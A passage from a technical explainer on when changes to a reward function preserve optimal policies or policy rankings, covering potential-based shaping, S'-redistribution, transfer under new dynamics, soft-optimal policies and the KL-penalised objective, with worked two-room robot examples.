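where the maximum is over the next action a' and the average E is over the next state s'. In words, the value of an action is its expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of acting as well as possible afterwards. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s') inside the average:

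Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max (Q*(s', a') − Φ(s'))].

The first three terms on the right are the shaped reward, so Q* − Φ satisfies the Bellman equation of the shaped problem. With γ below 1, that equation has only one solution, so Q* − Φ is the optimal Q-function after shaping. Shaping therefore subtracts the same amount Φ(s) from the value of every action available in state s, which leaves the optimal actions unchanged.

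In the flat, for example, staying in the kitchen has an optimal Q-value of 4 under the kitchen reward, and leaving it has ½. Under the doorway reward, the values are 0 and −3½. Both are lower by 4, the kitchen's potential, so staying is still better by 3½.

The same subtraction works for the value function of any policy, optimal or not. A policy that falls 0.1 short of the best return before shaping therefore falls 0.1 short afterwards.

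The optimal value V*(s) is a natural choice for the potential Φ(s), because subtracting it makes the optimal value after shaping zero everywhere. In the flat, V* is 1 in the hall and 4 in the kitchen. Shaping the kitchen reward with this potential gives 0 for going to the kitchen or staying there, −½ for staying in the hall and −3½ for leaving the kitchen. These are the advantages of the four actions, so the robot can behave optimally by choosing the action with the highest immediate reward. Anyone who knew V* would already have solved the task, but an estimate of it can still be a useful potential.

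Both proofs rely on the potential depending on the state alone. Forbes and colleagues describe a later extension in which the potential Φ(s, a) also depends on the action, so that a designer can advise the agent on what to do. The optimal Q-value of each action then falls by Φ(s, a). Because this amount can differ between actions, it can change which action has the highest Q-value, so the agent has to add Φ(s, a) back before it chooses.

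### Why no other added reward is always safe

The other half of the theorem is about added rewards that don't have this form. Fix a finite set of states, at least two actions and a discount factor. Let F(s, a, s') be an added reward that no potential can produce. Ng and colleagues proved that there are then some dynamics and some reward function R for which no policy that is optimal under R + F is optimal under R. (Without discounting, they assume an absorbing state that every policy eventually reaches, and F needs to have the potential form only for steps from other states.)

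The idea of a proof is short. Suppose that F adds up to the same discounted total along every endless course of events that starts in state s, and call this total −Φ(s). Separating the first step from the rest gives

−Φ(s) = F(s, a, s') − γΦ(s'),

which rearranges to F(s, a, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s). So F is potential shaping. Any other F must have different totals, say 5 and 3, along two courses of events from the same state. Now choose dynamics that let the agent pick either course, and a reward function that makes the second better by 1. Adding F makes the first better by 1, and the optimal choice changes. A full proof also has to deal with courses of events that pass through the same state more than once.

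The dynamics and reward function in this argument are chosen to suit F, so the theorem doesn't show that F changes which policies are optimal in the environment a designer actually has. For example, the bonus reward in the flat adds 2 for walking from the hall to the kitchen and nothing for any other step. No potential can produce this bonus, because adding nothing for staying put requires a potential of zero in both rooms, and then walking between them adds nothing either. Yet "always kitchen" is the only optimal policy with or without the bonus.

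The same bonus does change the optimal policy if the reward for the walk is −3 instead of −1. Without the bonus, going to the kitchen and staying there is worth −3 + ½ × 4 = −1, so a robot in the hall should stay where it is. The bonus raises this value to 1, so the robot should go to the kitchen.

Positive scaling is not a counterexample to the theorem, which requires a fixed added reward F to preserve optimal policies for every reward function. Doubling a reward function R amounts to adding F = R, which leaves the optimal policies for R unchanged, but adding the same F to a different reward function could easily change which policy is best.

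The 1999 result also assumes that the designer knows nothing about the dynamics, so that any action might lead from any state to any other. Designers usually know more. For example, they know that a robot in a grid can't jump from one corner to the opposite one, even if they don't know where the walls are. Jenner and colleagues proved that potential shaping is still the only safe addition under a much weaker condition. The condition is that whenever a state has two possible next states, two different actions could lead to them, so the agent might have a choice. A grid with unknown walls meets this condition. If the designer knows the dynamics completely, other changes become safe too, such as moving reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the action's average reward.

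### Constant shifts and the ends of episodes

A constant shift is potential shaping with the same potential k in every state. Each step then gains γk − k = (γ − 1)k, which equals c if

k = c/(γ − 1).

For γ = 0.9 and c = 1, the potential is −10 everywhere. Shaping subtracts the potential of the starting state from each return, so every policy's return rises by 10, which agrees with the earlier formula c/(1 − γ).

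Potential shaping explains why a constant shift can change optimal behaviour when episodes can end at different times. After an episode ends, the agent stays in an absorbing state where every reward is zero. Shaping adds γΦ − Φ to each step there, and with γ below 1 this is zero only if the absorbing state's potential Φ is zero. If γ = 0.9 and every other state has potential −10, shaping adds 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1 to an ordinary step but 0.9 × 0 + 10 = 10 to the step that ends the episode. In general, shaping that adds c to every ordinary step must add c/(1 − γ) to the last one, whereas a constant shift adds only c.

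Adding 1 to every reward makes the reward on the last step 9 lower than correct shaping would. This acts as a penalty of 9 for reaching the end, and discounting reduces its weight the longer the agent delays finishing. In the maze, where the shift was 2, the reward on the last step was 18 too low.

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the same problem can arise with any potential. If an episode stops after N steps in state s_N, the sum in the first proof stops there too, and the return changes by

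γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

The agent can influence where and when the episode ends, though not Φ(s₀). In his example, one action leads to a goal with reward 0 and potential 1,000, and another leads to a goal with reward 100 and potential 10. The starting state has potential 0. After shaping, the first action earns 1,000γ and the second earns 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the goal with reward 0 whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

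Grześ had earlier suggested adding no shaping reward on the last step, but this doesn't solve the problem, because the sum then ends one step sooner and still includes the potential of the state before the goal. Setting the potential of the final state to zero and still applying the formula to the last step does solve it. If the potential has risen along the way, the shaping reward on the last step cancels the whole gain.

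Without discounting, all final states need only have the same potential. The goal on the four-square path has a potential of 9, which adds 9 to the return of every route that reaches it.

If training cuts each episode off after a fixed number of steps, any state might be the last one. The last state's potential must be zero for that episode, as with a goal, but the same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that continue past it.

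A non-zero final potential is occasionally harmless for another reason. *Robusta* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2021) trained an agent to select input features for a classifier, one at a time. The agent's only reward came at the end and measured how well the classifier did on clean and noisy data. The potential was the same measure applied to the features selected so far. The final potential therefore equalled the final reward, so without discounting, shaping doubled the return and subtracted a constant. This is a positive scaling and a shift of whole returns, and neither changes which policy is best.

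Setting the final potential to zero also has a drawback. Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues (2023) consider tasks with no reward except at a goal in *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping*. If the final potential is zero, every episode from the same start that misses the goal has the same return, however close the agent came. Comparing the returns of failed episodes therefore doesn't help locate the goal.

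Cipollone and colleagues kept non-zero final potentials, which they computed by first solving a simplified version of the task, such as a map that shows only rooms. To avoid learning the wrong policy, they trained two learners on the same experience. The first learned from the shaped reward and controlled exploration. The second learned from the original reward and supplied the final policy. They proved that the second learner converges to an optimal policy, provided its algorithm can learn from behaviour other than its own.

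### The gridworld experiments

Ng and colleagues tested potential shaping in a square grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners. The agent could try to move in any of the four compass directions. A move succeeded with probability 0.8 and otherwise went in a random direction. Each step gave a reward of −1, with no discounting.

Their potential was an estimate of the optimal value. Since an attempt to move towards the goal makes about 0.8 steps of progress, a state d steps from the goal should take about d/0.8 attempts, so they set

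Φ₀(s) = −d/0.8.

Moving one step closer to the goal raises this potential by 1.25, and moving one step away lowers it by 1.25. With the reward of −1 per step included, the agent gets 0.25 for moving closer and −2.25 for moving away. An attempt to move towards the goal then has an average reward of about zero, as it would if the potential were the exact optimal value. Ng, Harada and Russell also tried half this potential to test a less accurate estimate.

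A second task required the agent to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. Here the state included the flags already collected. The potential was

Φ₀(s) = −((5 − n − 0.5)/5) × t,

where n is the number of subgoals achieved and t is an estimate of the number of steps needed to reach the goal. The 0.5 treats the agent as halfway to its next subgoal. The potential thus rises from −0.9t at the start to −0.1t when only the goal is left. A second version used a more finely tuned estimate.

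Ng, Harada and Russell concluded that potentials based on distance and on subgoals can substantially reduce learning time. They tested these potentials on small tasks where a good estimate of the optimal value was easy to write down. The theorem guarantees that any potential leaves the optimal policies unchanged, but it doesn't guarantee faster learning, and a poor potential can slow learning down.

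### Why equivalent rewards can be learned at different speeds

Two reward functions with the same optimal policies can still send a learner in different directions before it has found any of them. Suppose the robot in the flat uses Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps an estimate of Q for each action in each state. After each step it moves the estimate towards what it has just observed:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s', a') − Q(s, a)].

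Here r is the reward just received and α is the learning rate. Suppose α = ½, all estimates start at zero, and the robot always takes the action with the highest estimate.

Under the kitchen reward, the robot's first walk from the hall to the kitchen earns −1, so the estimate for walking falls to −½, while the estimate for staying in the hall is still 0. The next time the robot starts in the hall, it therefore stays there, and since staying earns 0, it never tries the walk again. Under the doorway reward, the same first walk earns 1 and the estimate rises to ½, so the robot goes to the kitchen again next time. The optimal policy is the same under both rewards, but the robot finds it without an extra rule that makes it explore only under the doorway reward.

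Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that potential-based shaping has the same effect on a Q-learner as adding the potential Φ(s) to its initial estimates for every state s. If one learner receives the shaped rewards, another receives the original rewards but starts with the adjusted estimates, and both go through the same experiences, their estimates always change by the same amounts.

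The proof is by induction. Suppose that the second learner's estimates have been equal to Q(s, a) + Φ(s) so far, where Q(s, a) is the first learner's estimate. The second learner's next correction, the term in square brackets, is

r + γ max (Q(s', a') + Φ(s')) − Q(s, a) − Φ(s).

Taking Φ(s') out of the maximum gives r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s', a') − Q(s, a), which is the correction of the learner with shaped rewards. So the two sets of estimates still differ by Φ(s) after the step.

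In each state, the two learners' estimates differ by the same amount for every action, so the learners also choose actions with the same probabilities, as long as their rule depends only on differences between estimates. Such rules include always taking the action with the highest estimate, doing so except for an occasional random choice, and the Boltzmann rule. In the flat, a robot with the kitchen reward that starts with estimates of 4 in the kitchen also raises its estimate for the walk to ½ on the first try, since −1 + ½ × 4 = 1.

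Wiewiora concluded that when the learner stores its estimates in a table, a programmer might as well set the starting values instead of shaping the rewards. Shaping may be more useful when there are too many states for a table. Teaching notes from MIT (2022) add that shaping the rewards can be easier than changing the starting values if the learner uses an approximate value function. According to Forbes and colleagues, potentials that change over time still preserve optimal policies, but, unlike with fixed potentials, no choice of starting values can reproduce their effect.

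The equivalence shows how a bad potential can slow learning. Wiewiora cites earlier results showing that when an agent searches for a goal with starting estimates that are too low, the search time can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. If the estimates are too high and the environment is deterministic, the time grows only polynomially, because each action the agent tries turns out worse than expected and it moves on to others.

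An algorithm that doesn't carry its estimates forward in this way may gain nothing from shaping. R-max, for example, builds a model of the environment and computes an optimal plan from it. It encourages exploration by assuming that unfamiliar states are as valuable as possible. Grześ points out that potentials in familiar states don't affect this plan, since shaping preserves optimal policies in the model too. Only the potentials of unfamiliar states can change where the agent explores.

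*Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2022) applies the same idea to constant shifts in deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network estimates Q. Adding b to every reward raises the true Q-values by b/(1 − γ), but a new network's estimates still start near zero. With γ = 0.99, subtracting 0.5 from every reward lowers the true values by 50, so the initial estimates are about 50 too high by comparison. The agent then tends to try actions it hasn't tried before. Adding a positive constant instead makes the agent keep to actions it has already seen rewarded.

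The experiments mostly agreed with this account. In a car-control task and four small navigation tasks, subtracting 0.5 from the reward improved a standard deep Q-learner. A popular exploration method, which adds a bonus for unfamiliar situations, did worse than the plain learner in the same tasks. Everything is unfamiliar at the start of training, so the bonus acts like a positive constant shift. The method helped once the researchers subtracted enough to keep the bonus below zero. When agents had to learn from a fixed set of recorded data, where untested actions are risky, adding a constant improved the results and subtracting one made them worse.

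Sun and colleagues attribute these effects to the starting estimates, but some of the tasks can also end early. This matters little in the navigation tasks, because discounting already favours the shortest route to the goal, as does a negative shift. It matters more for Hopper, one of the robots in the tests on recorded data, because a positive constant also rewards the robot for staying upright. The shift may therefore have changed which behaviour was best as well as how the agent learned it.

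## Same optimal policies in one environment, in every environment, or the same ranking of policies

Which changes to a reward function are harmless depends on whether the dynamics are known and fixed, and on whether the changes must preserve the full ranking of policies or only which policies are optimal.

| What has to stay the same | Changes that keep it the same |
|---|---|
| The optimal policies, under all dynamics | Positive scaling and potential shaping |
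| The policy ordering, under one set of dynamics | Positive scaling, potential shaping, and moving reward between an action's possible next states (S'-redistribution) |
| The optimal policies, under one set of dynamics | Any change that leaves the same actions best in every state |

Each row allows everything in the row above it. The discount factor is the same throughout.

### Equivalent under all dynamics

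Jenner and colleagues point out that potential shaping is safe under any dynamics and from any starting distribution, so one can replace a reward function with a shaped version before knowing where an agent will use it. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) uses this to make learned rewards easier for people to read. The potential is a neural network, trained so that the shaped reward scores well on a chosen measure of simplicity.

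The theorem of Ng and colleagues rules out every other fixed addition, but not changes tailored to one particular reward function. Skalse handles these with the von Neumann-Morgenstern utility theorem. If two reward functions always agree on which of two lotteries over infinite trajectories from the same state is better, then the return under one is a positive multiple of the return under the other, plus a constant. Positive scaling accounts for the multiple, and only potential shaping can produce the constant difference in return. So two reward functions agree on all such lotteries exactly when they differ by positive scaling and potential shaping.

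The test is slightly too strict, because no combination of policy and dynamics can produce some of these lotteries. Skalse gives a counterexample, which can be adapted to the flat. The robot can press a button in the hall. A press earns 1 if the robot is still in the hall afterwards and ½ if it ends up in the kitchen, and nothing else earns anything. Scaling and shaping can't swap the 1 and the ½, but the swap leaves the ranking of policies unchanged under all dynamics. Under any given dynamics, a press earns a fixed positive amount on average, so both reward functions rank policies by how often they press the button, with later presses counting for less.

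The exception would disappear if another action in the hall earned 0.7 and both actions kept the robot in the hall, because the swap would then change which action was better. Skalse doesn't work out the full set of such exceptions, so the first row of the table is exact only for the stricter test.

### The same ranking when the dynamics are known

Suppose an action leads to one of two rooms with equal chance. One reward function gives 4 when the action leads to the left room and 0 when it leads to the right, and another swaps these rewards. The action's expected reward is 2 under both. The agent can choose the action but not the room, so replacing one reward function with the other changes no policy's expected return.

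This is an S'-redistribution. Two reward functions differ in this way if, for every state s and action a,

E[R₁(s, a, S')] = E[R₂(s, a, S')],

where S' is the random next state and the average uses the actual dynamics. The condition also allows any change at all to the reward for a step that never happens. In the flat, the robot always reaches the room it chooses, so the reward for choosing the kitchen and ending up in the hall could be a million without affecting anything.

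Only the average matters because of the way rewards enter the Bellman equation. For any policy,

Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S')] + γE[V(S')].

If every average reward stays the same, so do all the Q-values. Conversely, subtracting γE[V(S')] from Q(s, a) gives the average reward, so changing any average changes at least one Q-value. Skalse and colleagues conclude that S'-redistributions are exactly the changes that leave the Q-function the same.

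Skalse and Abate proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that two reward functions rank all policies the same way in a given environment if and only if one can be turned into the other by positive scaling, potential shaping and S'-redistribution. The three steps can be applied in any order, and the result holds for any starting distribution as long as the agent can reach every state.

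The result holds only within one environment, though. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) states that the shaping has to use that environment's discount factor and the S'-redistribution has to use its dynamics. Suppose the agent could instead take an action that earns 1 for certain, with the same prospects afterwards. At even odds of reaching the two rooms, the rewards (4, 0) and (0, 4) both average 2, so the uncertain action is better under either reward function. If the chances become 0.9 and 0.1, the averages change to 3.6 and 0.4, and the uncertain action is better only under the first.

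### The same optimal policies when the dynamics are known

The bonus reward has the same optimal policy as the kitchen reward but a different policy ordering, so it can't be a combination of scaling, shaping and S'-redistribution. It belongs to a larger class that Skalse and colleagues call optimality-preserving transformations. A reward function R₂ is in this class relative to R₁ if it is possible to choose a number ψ(s) for each state such that

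E[R₂(s, a, S') + γψ(S')] ≤ ψ(s)

for every state s and action a, with equality exactly when a is an optimal action in s under R₁.

To construct a reward function with the same optimal policies, we can choose any value for each state, then set the rewards of the originally optimal actions so that the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state equals the value chosen for the current state. The reward for every other action only has to make this sum smaller than the chosen value, by any amount.

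For example, if both rooms in the flat have the value 10 and γ = ½, then going to the kitchen and staying there, which are optimal under the kitchen reward, must each earn 10 − ½ × 10 = 5. Staying in the hall and leaving the kitchen can earn anything below 5, say 4.9 and −1,000 respectively. The resulting reward function is very different from the original, but "always kitchen" is still the only optimal policy.

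The inequality works because it is the Bellman equation for optimal values in another form. In each state, at least one action reaches ψ(s) and none exceeds it, so

ψ(s) = max E[R₂(s, a, S') + γψ(S')],

where the maximum is over actions. The optimal value function of R₂ is the only solution of this equation, so ψ must be that function, and the actions that reach the maximum are the optimal ones. By construction, these are the actions that were optimal under R₁. Conversely, if R₁ and R₂ share their optimal actions, then the optimal values of R₂ will serve as ψ. For the bonus reward these are 3 in the hall and 4 in the kitchen. Walking to the kitchen gives 1 + ½ × 4 = 3 and staying there gives 2 + ½ × 4 = 4, as required, while staying in the hall and leaving the kitchen both give only 1½.

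Two reward functions can have the same optimal policy but rank the other policies differently. Suppose an agent has to choose between A, B and C, whose true rewards are 3, 2 and 1 and whose learned rewards are 3, 1 and 2. The agent picks A under both, so nobody could detect the mistake from its choices as long as A is available. If A becomes unavailable, an agent with the learned reward picks C and gets a true reward of 1, when it could have had 2 by picking B.

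Unlike the two-room example, this one doesn't involve chance. The learned reward never had to rank B and C correctly. If it had matched the whole policy ordering, losing A would have done no harm, because removing an option only shrinks the set of policies, and two reward functions that rank all the policies alike also rank the remaining ones alike. This is a good reason to want the same ranking even if the agent will only ever follow the best policy it can find.

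Skalse proved that such hidden disagreements are possible in every environment with more than one state or more than two actions. The geometry of the problem explains why environments with one state and at most two actions are an exception.

### Occupancy measures and the geometry of rewards

The expected return of a policy depends on how often the policy makes each kind of step and on how much each step earns. A policy's occupancy measure is a list of how often it makes each step (s, a, s'), on average, with a step at time t counting γ^t. Multiplying each entry by the reward for that step and adding up the results gives the expected return:

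J(π) = the sum of η(s, a, s') × R(s, a, s') over all steps,

where η is the occupancy measure of π. This is a dot product of two lists of numbers. The occupancy measure doesn't depend on the reward, and for a given policy the return is linear in the reward.

The table shows the occupancy measures of the robot's four deterministic policies. It leaves out steps that can't happen, since their entries are zero. Each row adds up to 1/(1 − γ) = 2.

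| Policy | Stay in the hall | Hall to kitchen | Stay in the kitchen | Kitchen to hall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always kitchen | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Never move | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Always hall | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Always move | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

For "always kitchen", the kitchen reward gives 0.5 × (−1) + 1.5 × 2 = 2.5, as before.

These four columns contain only two independent numbers. A robot can't leave a room more often than it arrives there or starts there, so the dynamics tie the columns together. Once we know how much a policy stays in the hall (call this h) and how much it leaves the kitchen (call this k), the other two entries follow. Substituting them gives the expected return of every policy, including the randomised ones:

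- kitchen reward: 2.5 − ½h − 3½k
- doorway reward: 0.5 − ½h − 3½k
- bonus reward: 3.5 − 1½h − 2½k

The coefficients of h and k are the advantages of staying in the hall and of leaving the kitchen under "always kitchen". Only these two coefficients of a reward function affect how policies compare in this flat. The kitchen and doorway rewards have the same coefficients, so they differ only in the constant.

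On a graph with h and k as its axes, the four policies are the corners of a quadrilateral, and the randomised policies fill it in. Policies with the same return lie on a straight line. The lines for different returns are parallel, and the return rises steadily from one side of the quadrilateral to the other. If two reward functions rank all the policies the same way, the lines for one must be parallel to the lines for the other, and both returns must rise towards the same side. One return is then a positive multiple of the other plus a constant.

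This argument works only if we include randomised policies. If staying in the hall gave a reward of −0.1 instead of 0, the coefficient of h would change from −½ to −0.6. The four policies at the corners would keep their order, but the lines would tilt slightly, reversing the order of some pairs of randomised policies.

On another graph, each reward function is a point whose coordinates are its two coefficients. Reward functions with the same policy ordering as the kitchen reward form a single ray from the origin, along which the coefficients have a ratio of 1 to 7. The bonus reward lies on a different ray, with a ratio of 3 to 5. "Always kitchen" is the only optimal policy whenever both coefficients are negative, which covers a quarter of the plane. So the optimal policy determines the signs of the two coefficients, and the policy ordering also determines their ratio.

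With one state and two actions, there is only one coefficient, and the ranking of policies depends only on its sign. Knowing the optimal action is therefore enough to know the whole ranking, which is why Skalse's result has an exception for this case.

The same counting works in larger environments. With 10 states and 4 actions, a reward function has 10 × 4 × 10 = 400 entries. Each of the 40 state-action pairs has ten rewards, one for each possible next state. These ten rewards can vary in nine independent ways without changing their average, so S'-redistribution accounts for 40 × 9 = 360 dimensions. Potential shaping has one potential for each state, so it accounts for 10 more. The remaining 30 dimensions can affect the ranking of policies. With S states and A actions, S(A − 1) dimensions remain.

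Skalse's proof that no further changes preserve the ranking of policies gets the same number by counting the ways policies can vary. A policy has three free probabilities in each of the ten states, since the four must add up to 1. No two policies that give every action some chance have the same occupancy measure, so the occupancy measures vary in 30 independent directions. Changing the reward along any of these directions changes the difference in expected return between some policies. S'-redistribution and shaping account for the other 370 dimensions, so the only other change that preserves the ranking is positive scaling, which changes the length of the reward's 30-dimensional part but not its direction.

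If every state has a single optimal action, an observer who knows only the optimal policy knows much less. The 30 advantages of the other actions must all be negative, but each can have any size.

The distance between two reward functions in the full 400-dimensional space is a poor guide to whether they have the same optimal policies or rank policies the same way. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that we can shrink a reward function and its negative until they almost coincide, and they will still rank policies in opposite orders.

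### Using a learned reward under new dynamics

Developers often train in a simulator and then use the result in the real world, where the dynamics differ slightly. Skalse and colleagues proved that the result can be arbitrarily bad there, even if the learned reward was perfect for the simulator.

Take any true reward function R₁ and two different sets of dynamics, one for training and one for use. Choose any number L(s, a) for each state and action. The theorem states that there is a reward function R₂ with two properties:

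- R₂ differs from R₁ only by S'-redistribution under the training dynamics.
- Under the new dynamics, the average reward of R₂ is L(s, a) for every state and action where the two sets of dynamics differ.

The proof takes one action at a time and solves two equations. In the example with the two rooms, let x and y be the rewards for ending up in the left and right room. Keeping the training average at 2 while making the new average −100 requires

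½x + ½y = 2 and 0.9x + 0.1y = −100.

The solution is x = −125.5 and y = 129.5. A solution always exists because two different probability distributions can't be multiples of one another. So an action worth 2 on average in training can be worth −100, or any other amount, in use.

If an agent's behaviour depends on rewards only through its Q-function, no observation of the agent in the training environment can rule out this reward function. This is true of optimal and Boltzmann-rational agents, and Skalse and colleagues show that observing soft-optimal agents cannot rule it out either.

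Skalse later proved that changing the dynamics for only one state and action is enough to almost completely reverse how one reward function ranks policies relative to another. The two reward functions can agree in training, while under the new dynamics one gives that action a huge average reward and the other gives it a huge penalty. These values outweigh all other rewards, so one reward function ranks policies by how much they use the action and the other by how much they avoid it.

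These are worst cases, and small changes in the dynamics do this much damage only when rewards are extreme. If the chances in the example moved only from 50–50 to 51–49, an average of −100 would require rewards of −5,098 and 5,102. The theorem doesn't limit the size of rewards, but if we know that they all lie between 0 and 4, moving one percentage point of probability can change an action's average reward by at most 0.04. Skalse also argues that if the true reward is probably simple and the learning algorithm looks for simple rewards, then only the ambiguity among simple reward functions matters.

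When the dynamics change more, ordinary-looking rewards are enough. Skalse describes a grid without edges, where an agent that leaves on one side comes back on the other. On a slippery floor, an agent that tries to go right moves right, up-right or down-right with equal chance, and the other three directions work the same way. On a dry floor, it moves in the direction it chooses. The table gives two reward functions of the kind he means.

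| Direction the agent actually moves | Plain reward | Diagonal reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | −1 |
| Up-right or down-right | 1 | 2 |
| Up or down | 0 | 0 |
| Up-left or down-left | −1 | −2 |
| Left | −1 | 1 |

On the slippery floor, trying to go right earns 1 on average under both reward functions. The plain reward gives 1 every time, and the diagonal reward gives (−1 + 2 + 2)/3. Trying to go left earns −1 on average under both, and trying to go up or down earns 0. The two reward functions are therefore equivalent there, and the agent should always go right. The dry floor has no diagonal moves, so the agent should go left under the diagonal reward but still go right under the plain reward.

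### Rewards that ignore the next state

Skalse and colleagues note that their transfer theorem relies on rewards that depend on the next state. Many researchers use a simpler reward R(s, a), which depends only on the current state and the action. Each action in a given state then has just one reward, so there is no reward to move between the action's outcomes, and S'-redistribution is impossible.

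Restricting the reward to the form R(s, a) helps only if the true reward ignores the next state, and even then it doesn't make transfer safe. Potential shaping preserves the optimal policies under all dynamics because it uses the state the agent actually reaches. A reward R(s, a) can't depend on that state, but it can include the average of the shaping term under the training dynamics. Adding this average preserves the optimal policies in training but may change them under other dynamics.

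The doorway reward shows how this can fail. Because the robot in the flat always reaches the room it chooses, we can write the doorway reward as a reward for choices instead of arrivals, so that choosing the kitchen when in the hall earns 1. We can write the kitchen reward in the same way, so that each attempt to walk to the kitchen earns a reward of −1 for the battery it uses. If someone then locks the kitchen door from the inside, a robot that chooses the kitchen stays in the hall. The robot should stop trying under the kitchen reward, because every attempt earns −1, but should keep trying forever under the doorway reward, because every attempt earns 1.

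If we had calculated the shaping from the room where the robot actually ends up, a failed attempt would have gained ½ × 0 − 0 = 0. Its reward would have stayed at −1, and the two reward functions would still agree.

### A different discount factor

Rewards that differ by potential shaping stay equivalent however the dynamics change, but not when the discount factor changes. The kitchen and doorway rewards are equivalent for γ = ½ but have different optimal policies for γ = ¼. Under the kitchen reward, the discounted benefit of reaching the kitchen no longer outweighs the penalty for walking there, so a robot in the hall should stay. Under the doorway reward, entering the kitchen still earns 1 and staying there carries no penalty, so the robot should go.

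The doorway reward credits the robot with the kitchen's future value as soon as it enters, and the amount is correct only for γ = ½. Skalse proved that this problem arises for any two different discount factors, unless the agent's actions don't affect where it goes. The mismatch grows with the potential, so even a tiny difference in discount factor can reverse a choice if the potential is large enough.

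Knowing something about the true reward can remove the ambiguity. For example, if only one particular step earns any reward, no two candidate reward functions differ by potential shaping, because shaping would give other steps nonzero reward. This helps only if the assumption is true and the learning algorithm enforces it.

### Learning from more than one environment

Another remedy is to observe the same agent under different dynamics. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how demonstrations by a soft-optimal expert in one environment leave some directions of reward space undetermined. These directions depend on the environment, so a learned reward transfers only to dynamics where much the same directions matter.

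In the two-room example, an average reward of 2 at even odds is compatible with (4, 0), (0, 4) and infinitely many other pairs. If a second environment has chances of 0.9 and 0.1 and an average reward of 3.6, only (4, 0) fits both averages.

According to the 2026 paper, earlier work had shown that demonstrations under as few as two sufficiently different dynamics can resolve the ambiguity. But two averages can't determine a separate reward for each of ten next states, so a result like this needs a simpler reward, such as one that depends only on the state and action. In the paper's new method, the learner chooses the dynamics for the expert's next demonstration to find a transferable reward from as few demonstrations as possible.

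## When the scale of a reward changes behaviour

Doubling every reward doubles every policy's expected return, so an agent that exactly maximises return behaves as before. The scale matters when the agent also maximises something else, such as a bonus for randomness, or when someone adds the reward to another reward.

### Soft-optimal policies and temperature

A soft-optimal policy maximises

J(π) + τH(π),

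where J(π) is the expected return and H(π) is the policy's entropy, a measure of how random its choices are, added up over time with the usual discounting. A certain choice has entropy 0 and a fair coin toss has entropy log 2, or about 0.69. The temperature τ is a positive number that sets how much reward the agent will give up for randomness.

If we multiply the reward by λ, the objective becomes

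λJ(π) + τH(π) = λ[J(π) + (τ/λ)H(π)].

The λ in front doesn't affect which policy is best, so multiplying the reward by λ has the same effect as dividing the temperature by λ.

In a task with only one choice, the soft-optimal policy takes each action with probability proportional to exp(r/τ), where r is the action's reward and τ is the temperature. If there are two actions whose rewards differ by 1, and τ is 1, the agent takes the better one with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73 per cent. If we triple the rewards, the gap grows to 3 and the probability rises to 95 per cent. If we instead divide the original rewards by ten, it falls to 52 per cent.

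In longer tasks the agent also counts the randomness it can enjoy later. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the soft version of the Bellman equation, which for a general temperature is

Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S') + γV(S')], with V(s) = τ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/τ).

The sum is over actions, and the policy takes action a with probability exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/τ). The only change from the ordinary equation is that V(s) is this logarithm instead of the largest Q-value.

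Under these equations, with the kitchen reward and a temperature of 1, a soft-optimal robot in the hall stays there 44 per cent of the time. The Boltzmann-rational robot stayed slightly less often, 38 per cent of the time, because it ignores the bonus for future randomness, which is larger in the hall because the choice there is more evenly balanced. Tripling the kitchen reward reduces the soft-optimal robot's probability of staying to 20 per cent.

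The scale can also change which action is most likely. Suppose action A earns 1 and ends the task, while action B earns ½ and leads to a final choice between four actions that earn nothing. At temperature 1 and without discounting, that choice adds an entropy bonus of log 4, or 1.39. B is then worth 1.89, and the agent takes it 71 per cent of the time. If all rewards are ten times larger, A is worth 10 and B only 6.39, so the agent takes A 97 per cent of the time.

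Potential shaping, by contrast, leaves soft-optimal policies unchanged. If every Q-value in a state falls by Φ(s), then

τ log Σ exp((Q(s, a) − Φ(s))/τ) = τ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/τ) − Φ(s),

so V(s) also falls by Φ(s). The maximum has the same property, which is why the proof for exactly optimal policies carries over: Q − Φ and V − Φ solve the soft equations for the shaped reward, and Q − V stays the same. A soft-optimal robot with the doorway reward therefore also stays in the hall 44 per cent of the time. The proof for positive scaling doesn't carry over. The maximum of λQ is λ times the maximum of Q, but the logarithm of the sum doesn't scale in this way.

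Skalse and colleagues proved that, at a fixed temperature, two reward functions have the same soft-optimal policy exactly when they differ only by potential shaping and S'-redistribution. The same holds for Boltzmann-rational policies. Positive scaling can therefore change both kinds of policy, even though it preserves the policy ordering.

### Training a language model with a penalty

When developers train a language model on a learned reward, they usually penalise it for diverging from a reference model, often the same model before this stage of training. A learned reward is reliable mainly for responses like those in its training data, and the penalty helps keep the language model's responses similar to that data.

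For a prompt x and a response y, the quantity to maximise is

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π is the model in training and π_ref is the reference model. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses from π. It is zero if the two models agree and positive otherwise. The number β sets the weight of the penalty, so it acts like a temperature. (In the Boltzmann rule, β was the inverse of a temperature.)

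To find the optimum for one prompt, we can write the objective as a single average:

E[r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))].

Now define a new policy,

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

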